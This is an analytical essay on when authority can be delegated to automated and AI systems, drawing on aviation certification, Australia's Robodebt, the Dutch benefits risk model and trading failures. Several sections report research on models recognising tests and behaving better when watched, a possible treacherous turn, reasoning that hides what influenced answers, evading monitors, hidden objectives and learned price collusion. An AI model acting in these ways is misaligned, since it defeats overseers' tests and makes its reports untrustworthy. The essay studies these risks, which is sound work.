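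One advantage of AI is that it can build up experience much faster than aircraft can. A million copies of a model running at once complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Testing is also easier when a system acts less often. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, but an agent that makes one important decision a day could be tested on thousands of simulated days in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli allowed that very slow systems might be testable even to extreme reliability.

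Running many tests is useful only if someone can tell when the machine has failed. A mistaken legal summary, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for years. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that, because cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, the main doubts were now whether the simulation resembled real use and whether the program checking the answers was right.

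Testers also need to draw their cases at random from the situations the machine will face. They can do this reasonably well for a flight computer, whose sensors measure a fixed set of quantities within known ranges. An agent that takes requests in ordinary language has no such limits, and people will find new uses for it after testing ends.

Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, measured how much inconsistency an average score can hide. Their benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*, has 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Most of the wrong answers came from questions about images.

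The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the 86 per cent is not an estimate of how often these models fail in ordinary use. But it shows why a single correct answer is weak evidence about the next similar question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst usually matters more when authority is delegated.

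The most serious difference is that an AI might behave well because someone is testing it. Older software could do this only if people wrote it that way, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. In that case investigators could look for the people responsible and the code they had written. An AI model might acquire a similar habit in training without anyone intending it.

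There is good evidence that models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Those models are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse.

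AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. How much is hard to measure, because any experiment set up to measure it would also be a test.

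In that case the 3/n formula still gives a valid bound, but only on the failure rate during tests. Even a million faultless tests would not bound the failure rate in situations the model classifies as real.

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Even a perfect record in real use would not rule this out, because the AI would not yet have had the power that changes its behaviour. Giving it more authority would change the conditions in which it earned that record. By contrast, the extra authority of MCAS made an existing error more destructive but didn't give MCAS a reason to push the nose down. The experiments on test recognition support part of Bostrom's account by showing that a model's conduct can depend on what it believes about its situation. They are not evidence that any present model is waiting for a chance to take over.

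### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Aviation regulators have mostly dealt with these problems by restricting the kinds of AI they will consider. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covered models trained before approval and then frozen, but not systems that keep learning in operation. In November 2025 EASA issued its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, and consulted on it into February 2026. The proposal covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later.

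The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It recommends introducing AI step by step, building on experience with less critical uses. Neither agency has permanently banned learning in flight, but their documents don't give manufacturers a worked-out way to certify it.

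Freezing a model makes its service record meaningful again, because the record then describes the version still flying. Giving the model a narrow job, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, makes it easier to test on relevant inputs. Neither measure lets engineers trace each part of the model to a written requirement, which is the source of most of the confidence in ordinary flight software. The approach also works only because manufacturers accept these limits, whereas companies buy general-purpose agents largely to avoid specifying each task in advance.

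### Guarding AI with simpler systems

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently understand an AI model well enough to give it the kind of assurance that flight software has. They recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check what it does. Engineers can build these checking systems by conventional methods, so overall safety depends less on the AI.

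Suppose an AI controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a guard fails to stop one such error in a million. Together they would let through about one dangerous error in a billion hours. Nobody could test the AI directly to that standard, but by the same 3/n calculation, testers could check the guard's figure with about 3 million trials.

The multiplication is valid only if the guard doesn't tend to miss the errors the AI is most likely to make. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several of the programs together improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. A simple rule, such as a maximum payment, works differently from the AI, so it is a better guard than a second AI model.

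But simple rules need something definite to check. A payment limit only has to check the amount, whereas a guard for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which may require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby would then put a simpler guard around the first one, and so on until they reach a system that engineers can fully assure. This is plausible for a car, because a car can usually stop. It's harder to imagine the final guard for an agent that gives legal advice, because no simple system can recognise bad advice.

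Guards also bring dangers of their own, so a guard that can override a system needs the same scrutiny as that system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces one hazard but can itself fail. MCAS, a similar corrective function, was simple but acted on the readings of one faulty sensor.

### What evidence could justify more authority

A good record can justify more authority when the claim is modest and specific. For example, the company whose agent pays invoices needs about 30,000 payments in a row without a mistake to show that the agent makes a mistake in fewer than one payment in 10,000. If it finds one mistake, it needs about 47,000 payments in total. The payments should be a random sample of real ones, and the people checking them should look at the original invoices, not just the agent's explanations.

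That record would support letting the agent handle more payments of the same kind. It would give less support to raising the payment limit, since larger sums might attract more skilful fraudsters and so change the invoices the agent receives. When the supplier releases a new model, the company could run it alongside the old one for a while without letting it pay anyone, so that it builds up its own record before it has any authority.

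The company would need an independent reason for confidence to extend a model's authority far beyond what the record supports, as airlines have in design assurance. A guard could provide one, and so could a tested method of examining a model's internal workings. To test such a method, researchers could plant known faults in some models but not others, then ask inspectors to certify the safe ones without telling them which were which. About 60 correct certificates in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than one certificate in 20 is wrong. That is roughly the level of prior confidence in Bloomfield and Rushby's example. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The method may also not work on more capable models, so inspectors would have to repeat the test with each generation.

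Even this would not be enough for some kinds of authority. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest that risks to humanity's existence might call for a failure rate of one in a trillion, a thousand times stricter than the target for airliners. They also point out that learning from failures is no use where a single failure would be irreversible. Early warnings and near misses could still show that a system is unsafe, but their absence would not justify giving it a power that nobody could take back.

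## Does it matter whether a system's reasons can be read? The case of welfare decisions

Much of the confidence in flight software comes from written rules that engineers can check. Robodebt also had a written rule, and checking it required only division. Australia's government still used it for more than four years to demand money from people who often owed nothing. So a readable rule does not prevent harm by itself. But this one made a great difference to how the scheme ended, and people trying to stop a modern AI system could not count on having a rule they could read.

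### Robodebt's arithmetic

Under Australian law, the benefit someone is due depends on what they earned each fortnight. Robodebt used income figures covering longer periods, often a whole year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Department of Human Services obtained employers' reports of each person's income from the tax office, and a program compared them with what the person had declared while on benefit. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given. Wherever that average was too high for the benefit paid, the program recorded an overpayment.

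Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and correctly claims benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 she would have been due only A$150, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. It then adds a penalty of 10 per cent, and the department demands A$6,435 from her, although she owes nothing.

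In general, the debt is

D = Σ [b(rᵢ) − b(Y/26)]

where the sum covers the fortnights on benefit, rᵢ is the income reported for fortnight i, Y is the year's income, and b gives the benefit due at each level of income. For someone who earned the same amount every fortnight and reported it correctly, rᵢ equals Y/26 and the debt is zero. The method therefore worked for people with steady earnings and failed for people who needed benefit for only part of the year. Governments had encouraged exactly this kind of irregular work. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, they had changed the law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients into part-time and casual jobs.

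### Who had to prove what

For years the department had compared the two sets of records and used the differences to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact dates and payments. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. It wanted as few staff involved as possible because the expected savings depended on that. The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and later budgets added more years.

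Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who had to find evidence against a debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people got in touch. Some of those who later went online confirmed their annual income, as the letter asked, without any warning that the program would use their answer to calculate a debt. By 27 January 2017, the department had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

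This shift did as much damage as the averaging. If officers had needed proof before demanding money, a bad estimate would only have led them to check the file. Robodebt treated a missing reply as confirmation of the estimate, even when the letter had gone to an old address.

### Auditable but not effectively audited

People inside and outside the government pointed out the problem repeatedly.

| When | Warning or check | What followed |
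|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | Journalists and welfare groups reported plainly wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman reported on the scheme | He accepted that its debts were accurate on the available information |
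| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data alone could not establish a debt | The government gave up the practice in November |

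Some of the checks failed because officials misled the people carrying them out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence to prosecute, and it cleared four other people. Other checks failed for more ordinary reasons. For example, the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so recipients could not easily use earlier wins to support their own cases.

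Robodebt's notices did not explain how the debts were calculated, yet critics had worked out what was wrong within about three months of the full launch. The system was therefore close to being auditable. But an effective audit requires someone to find out why a system made its decisions and to make the agency act on the answer, and for years nobody could make the agency act.

The rule's simplicity made the debts easier to challenge and reverse. In November 2019 the government settled a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Because the same method had produced all the other averaged debts, the declaration undermined hundreds of thousands of them, and the department could identify which ones. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts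 of A$1.751 billion, but it could not undo all the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry.

### The Dutch model

The model that the Dutch tax administration used from April 2013 to November 2019 is a counterexample to the common assumption that earlier automated systems, unlike AI, were deterministic and readable. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, explains how it worked. Staff gave the model examples of benefit applications that officials had already found to be correct or incorrect. The model then gave more weight to the indicators that best separated the two groups, such as the distance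 between a family's home and its childcare provider.

Each month the model scored every pending application for childcare or rent benefit from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine in ten applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for. The results, along with some randomly chosen applications, became new examples for the model, so its weights changed over the years. This made it an adaptive system, though it may well have been deterministic between updates.

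The people who worked with the model could not read its reasons either. The officials who checked an application knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, partly because the officials did not know, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. When members of parliament asked for the model in 2021, the minister replied that nobody could turn it into readable documents at the press of a button. She instead sent more than 70 documents about it, but could not guarantee that the set was complete.

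EDRi, a digital rights network, says that European data protection law gave parents no right to a meaningful explanation because a person made the final decision. The later SCHUFA ruling might not have helped them, because a low score in that case almost always led to refusal. Dutch officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the selected applications, and left the payment unchanged or raised it in the rest.

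One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that learning made the discrimination worse, because the model kept flagging foreigners and then learned from the results. According to the minister's letter, however, nationality counted for less as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent benefit model after April 2019. The minister's account is a fair reply to Amnesty's claim about learning, but it does not show that the selection was neutral. A government analysis in 2022 found that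 another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect.

### How much harm came from the model

The benefits agency later studied how the model had affected people. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counted almost 93,000 applications that the model had selected, from more than 80,000 people. The government has recognised about 5,500 of these people as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. It has recognised tens of thousands of victims in total, so the model had not selected most of the victims.

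Staff then compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 chosen for checking in other ways. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. In the childcare files, leaving out those chosen because the applicant was a known victim, 146 of the 500 applicants selected by the model had been recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group, who were checked because they received large benefits.

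In both groups, officials broke the law that required them to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of documents. They sent one to 71 of the 221 people in the model's group who had not replied fully, and to only 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The rules themselves were also harsh, and they ruined people even though they were perfectly readable. For years, parents who could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole benefit. At times, officials could record "intent or gross negligence" just because a debt was above a certain amount, and people with that label could be refused a payment plan.

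But the study answers only half of the question. If s is the chance that the model selects someone from a particular group, and h is the chance of harm once officials check the file, then the harm the group suffers through the model is

s × h

The study found no sign that h was higher for people the model had selected, but it did not examine whether the selections were justified. If the model picked foreigners twice as often as other applicants with equally accurate claims, the foreigners suffered twice as much harm, even though officials treated everyone equally badly afterwards. Harsh law and careless practice explain why a check was so dangerous, but the model influenced who was checked. The agency says it cannot reconstruct the selections, so nobody can now say how many people the model put in danger who would otherwise have been left alone.

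### Explanations that may leave out the cause

A modern language model differs from both systems because it can produce an explanation on request, which looks like an improvement. *Vavilov and Generative AI*, an article on Canadian law, points out that lawyers used to assume AI could not justify its decisions, but recent experiments show that it can write persuasive, legally grounded reasons. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* suggests that AI could help officials write clearer reasons than they would alone, though a lazy official might let it make the decision as well.

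The reasons given for a decision can be produced separately from the decision itself. Australian Public Law's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes an arrangement in which one model recommends whatever result similar past cases received, and another writes the justification. A single model can also give reasons that omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so readers could not take detail as a sign of honesty.

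In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the same problem in hiring, a task closer to welfare decisions. They asked models to choose job applicants and varied the details that indicated race and sex. In realistic settings, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favour of black and female applicants. The models could infer race from details as slight as a college's name, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it.

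Other work is more encouraging. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. On such tasks, their models needed a lot of help to hide what they were doing. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor through their reasoning, and that longer reasoning generally helped. All these models are now old, and the percentages should not be applied to the ones agencies could buy today.

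The two sets of results are consistent. Working out a debt over 26 fortnights takes several steps, so a model that has to write them down will probably reveal a mistake such as averaging, whereas distrusting a claimant because of her surname requires no intermediate steps. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more useful for detecting calculation errors than for detecting discrimination, which was the main concern about the Dutch model.

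A language model may also give similar people different answers because of how they describe their income history, whereas a rule like Robodebt's gives two people with the same history the same result, even if it is wrong. If one claimant writes that she "helped out" at a shop and another writes that he "worked" there, for the same hours and pay, the model might treat only one of them as employed, and neither would have any way of knowing about the other.

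Human officials are an imperfect standard for comparison. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the one on the far right, but gave other reasons and denied that position had mattered. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and 88 per cent with another. AI has an advantage because an auditor can give it the same file again with one detail changed, while an official would remember the first file. But Robodebt's critics did not need such an experiment, because they could see what was wrong with the rule.

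### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to find out how it produces an answer, rather than relying on the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used.

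This shows that researchers can sometimes explain a single decision and catch a false account of it. But Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that understanding the result took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. A benefits file may run to many pages. Better tools and AI assistance have probably reduced the effort since March 2025. But a court would need to know how often the method gives a wrong explanation, as well as how often it gives a convincing one.

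Interpretability may be more useful for finding a fault that affects many decisions. Karvonen and Marks located patterns inside open models that corresponded to race and sex, and removed them while the models were running, after which the gap in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This was a small test with a planted fault, but it suggests that an auditor's success may depend heavily on access, which a government could require when it buys a system.

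### Australia's reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. People affected would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts would be able to examine the "business rules and algorithms". The commission also proposed a body that could monitor and audit automated systems.

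The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. The reform was still under way in March 2026, when *Administrative Law*, by the lawyers Palfrey and Sharpe (2026), listed it among the year's topics for government counsel. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the reform. A narrower change will, from 10 December 2026, require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially contribute to. These changes matter because Australian governments already use such technologies in hundreds of millions of decisions a year, according to Perry (2025), a Federal Court judge.

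Publishing the rules would work better for a system like Robodebt than for a language model. Experts can see the mistake in "divide by 26", but they could not find one by reading the billions of numbers that make up a language model. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to publish the instructions the agency gives it, the version in use and the results of tests on realistic cases. Where the law requires only arithmetic, an agency could also have AI write an ordinary program, have people check it, and use that program to calculate the payments. AI would then handle only the questions that need judgement, such as whether two people live as a couple, which are the hardest to audit.

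Australia already had readable rules in 2017. The Royal Commission's less technical proposals might have done more to stop Robodebt. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet include legal advice on whether a scheme needs new legislation, that important tribunal rulings be public, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. These measures should work the same way for AI, since they depend on what officials know and disclose.

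### Contesting an AI decision

A claimant first needs to know that AI was involved, and she needs a court that will hear the case. New Zealand's government argued that errors in an automated criminal record report were not subject to judicial review because a machine had made them. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2026, as Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* explains.

A court may not need to understand a model to rule on its decision. In Amato's case the court did not have to examine any code, because the question was whether averaged income was enough evidence of a debt. A tribunal reviewing an AI decision could likewise set aside the model's explanation and require the agency to prove the debt from payslips and bank records. This protects people well against wrong demands for money if the agency bears the burden of proof and cannot collect before the case is decided.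 Some hearings might take longer to arrange than they used to. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) observes that language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

That remedy would not have helped against the Dutch model's selections. An official can handle a file correctly even if it reached her desk because of discrimination. To detect this, an auditor needs many cases and a copy of the system as it was when it selected them, including the model version, instructions, settings and input documents. Amnesty International (2026) reports that authorities have also used risk profiling in Danish benefit fraud investigations and for French residence permits, so the problem extends beyond one Dutch agency.

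Suppose an auditor reruns 10,000 files after changing the applicant's nationality and everything that hints at it, and the decision changes in 300 of them. If nationality made no difference, about half of those changes would favour each group, and chance would rarely produce a split more uneven than 170 to 130. A split of 250 to 50 would be strong evidence of discrimination, even if nobody could explain any of the decisions. The auditor should also rerun some files unchanged, to see how often the decision changes anyway. The auditor can't do any of these reruns if the supplier has withdrawn the old version of the model and nobody kept a copy.

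When someone successfully challenges a decision, the agency also has to correct the same error for people who never brought a challenge. Every debt produced by averaging was easy to identify, but a fault in an AI model might affect one claimant in 50 with no obvious pattern. The agency would then have to rerun all the past cases on a corrected system and reopen those that came out differently.

The agency might prefer to avoid a general ruling. In 2019 another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. An agency using AI could do the same even more easily, by running a complainant's file again and accepting whichever answer is better for the complainant. Courts would therefore need the power to rule on the system even after the agency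 has withdrawn the challenged decision.

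## Does it matter that a system learns and pursues goals? From trading programs to AI agents

Critics of Robodebt found its fault by reading one rule. The rules behind two famous failures in automated trading were almost as simple, but the danger arose only when several programs ran together, so reading any one rule would not have revealed it. These programs did not learn or look for ways around their limits. AI systems can do both, so how far the trading failures are a guide to AI depends on how much those two abilities add to the danger.

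### Two failures of fixed rules

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes, in what is now called the Flash Crash. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced it to one large sale. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a mutual fund firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This is often a sensible way to sell 75,000 contracts, because a large sale usually moves the price less when many other people are trading.

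The rule in effect treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers quickly buy and resell, bought the first contracts. *What caused the flash crash* (The Economist, 2010) explains that they began selling about ten minutes later to reduce their holdings. Their sales added to the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures fell about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and traders who bought the cheap futures while selling shares spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts rapidly among themselves, which produced high volume but very little real buying.

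A simplified model shows how much depended on the other traders. Let Vₜ be the number of contracts traded in minute t, B the number that would change hands without the program, and k the number of times high-frequency traders resell each contract they get from it. Then

Vₜ₊₁ = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × Vₜ

Suppose B is 10,000 contracts a minute. If the traders resell each contract once, volume settles at about 12,200 a minute, and the program sells about 1,100 of them. If they resell each one nine times, volume rises towards 100,000 a minute and the program's sales towards 9,000. If they resell each one 11 times, volume grows every minute until the program runs out of contracts to sell or something interrupts it. The program's rule is the same in all three cases, so nobody could learn k, the number of resales, by reading it.

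Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some traders doubted the official account. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed records from the E-mini market, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three days before. If so, one group of programs, behaving as usual, contributed to a very unusual result once a large automated sale arrived. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' warning that automated programs can quickly make a market disorderly when they interact, and adds that the fall did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers meant to halt trading.

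The interaction at Knight Capital, a broker that sent customers' share orders to exchanges, took place inside one firm. In 2005 Knight moved some code in its order router, which left one of the router's functions defective, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. Nobody was meant to use that function any more, but Knight left it in place. In late July 2012 the firm made a mistake while installing new code on the router, and certain customer orders then activated the old function. It could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

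*SEC Charges Hedge Fund With Violations of Market Access Rule* says that in the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each. The SEC put Knight's eventual loss at more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had not connected its risk-monitoring tool to its order-entry system, so trading did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own limits.

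Fixed rules did not make these earlier systems predictable. A deterministic program can surprise everyone if its inputs come from other programs or if someone changes the software around it. Engineers therefore faced unpredictability before AI, although people who think AI differs too much for the precedents to help often cite it as a difference.

However, although people were too slow to intervene, neither program did anything to keep itself running. Knight's router went on sending orders while staff looked for the fault, but it did not hide the fault, and it would not have looked for another connection if they had disconnected it. The fund's program would have stopped selling if someone had cancelled the sale.

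### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Some newer trading and pricing programs work out their own strategies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two such programs in a simulated market, where each set the price of one seller's product. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that have brought higher rewards.

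A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate for every combination of situation and action. Here the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. Each could choose among 15 prices, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program corrects one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best next estimate)

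The estimate covers all future profit, with later profit counting for less. "Best next estimate" is the highest figure in the table for the new situation, δ is the weight given to the future, and α is the speed at which new experience replaces old. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. The program earns 0.3 and reaches a situation whose best estimate is 6. The figure in brackets is then 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15. The programs chose prices at random at first and increasingly relied on the table over time.

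Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate or see in advance how customers would respond to prices. They nevertheless learned to charge well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

Δ = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers act as a single monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent. If competition would give each seller £100 and monopoly £200, each would have earned £170 to £190.

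High prices alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. So Calvano and colleagues examined what happened when one program cut its price. The other cut its price too, and after a period of punishment both gradually raised their prices again. When the programs gave little weight to the future, so that later punishment mattered less, Δ fell to 16 per cent. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, also gained little. The high prices therefore depended on the threat of retaliation, which is what economists usually mean by collusion.

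The weakest point is that the programs learned slowly. In one typical setting, their behaviour took 850,000 periods to settle, which would be 97 years with hourly price changes or about 19 months with changes every minute. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market first. The programs still colluded substantially with three or four sellers, but less than with two.

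Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether the same could happen in a financial market, where prices also reveal information. In their simulation, several traders each have private information about what an asset is worth. They trade alongside people who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. A trader who buys aggressively on good news earns more that day but pushes the price up, leaving less profit for the others. If all of them trade cautiously, they earn more in total. Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as the traders, and the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing.

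The programs colluded in two ways, depending on the market. Where prices were informative, a large price movement meant that someone had probably traded aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously after small movements and aggressively after large ones, which punished any program that stopped colluding. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In markets with more random trading, prices revealed too little for that. The programs held back anyway because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading earns £30 half the time and loses £10 half the time, an average of £10, while cautious trading always earns £8. After an unlucky run, a program estimates that aggressive trading earns less than £8 and switches to cautious trading. It then rarely trades aggressively again, so its low estimate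 goes uncorrected. A lucky run does no lasting harm, because the program keeps trading aggressively and the new results bring its estimate back towards £10.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest against "artificial stupidity", because by the standard that Calvano and colleagues apply, profits that come from a failure to learn are not collusion, and a better program might compete them away. It is weaker against the programs that punish one another, because punishment discourages them from competing, as an agreement would. Calling the behaviour collusion also has legal consequences, since competition authorities mostly look for communication or shared intent and would find neither.

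Both studies show what programs can do in simplified markets, not what real firms' programs have done. Dou and colleagues describe theirs as a qualitative proof of concept, and all their traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Pricing programs may also help customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports some evidence that they let rents fall faster in a downturn, and theoretical work suggesting that better forecasts may tempt members of a cartel to undercut it. But learning programs are not confined to simulations. The SEC has approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning.

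For anyone delegating authority, the main lesson of these experiments is that a system pursuing an ordinary goal can find a harmful strategy that nobody gave it. The owner of either pricing program could truthfully say they had given it only the goal of making a profit. Still, the programs could do nothing except choose among 15 prices, so a regulator could have ruled out the five highest by removing them from the options.

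### Three kinds of adaptation

A Q-learning program updates its table of value estimates while it runs. AI agents also adapt, but usually in other ways, so calling both "learning" can obscure the difference.

| Kind of adaptation | What changes | Earlier example | Do current AI agents have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | The system's own stored numbers, as it works | Q-learning programs that go on experimenting | Usually not |
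| Memory within a task | What the system reads before its next step | A pricing program's record of the last prices | Yes, and some also keep notes between tasks |
| Replacement by a retrained version | The whole model | The Dutch benefits model, which staff updated with new examples | Yes, often within months |

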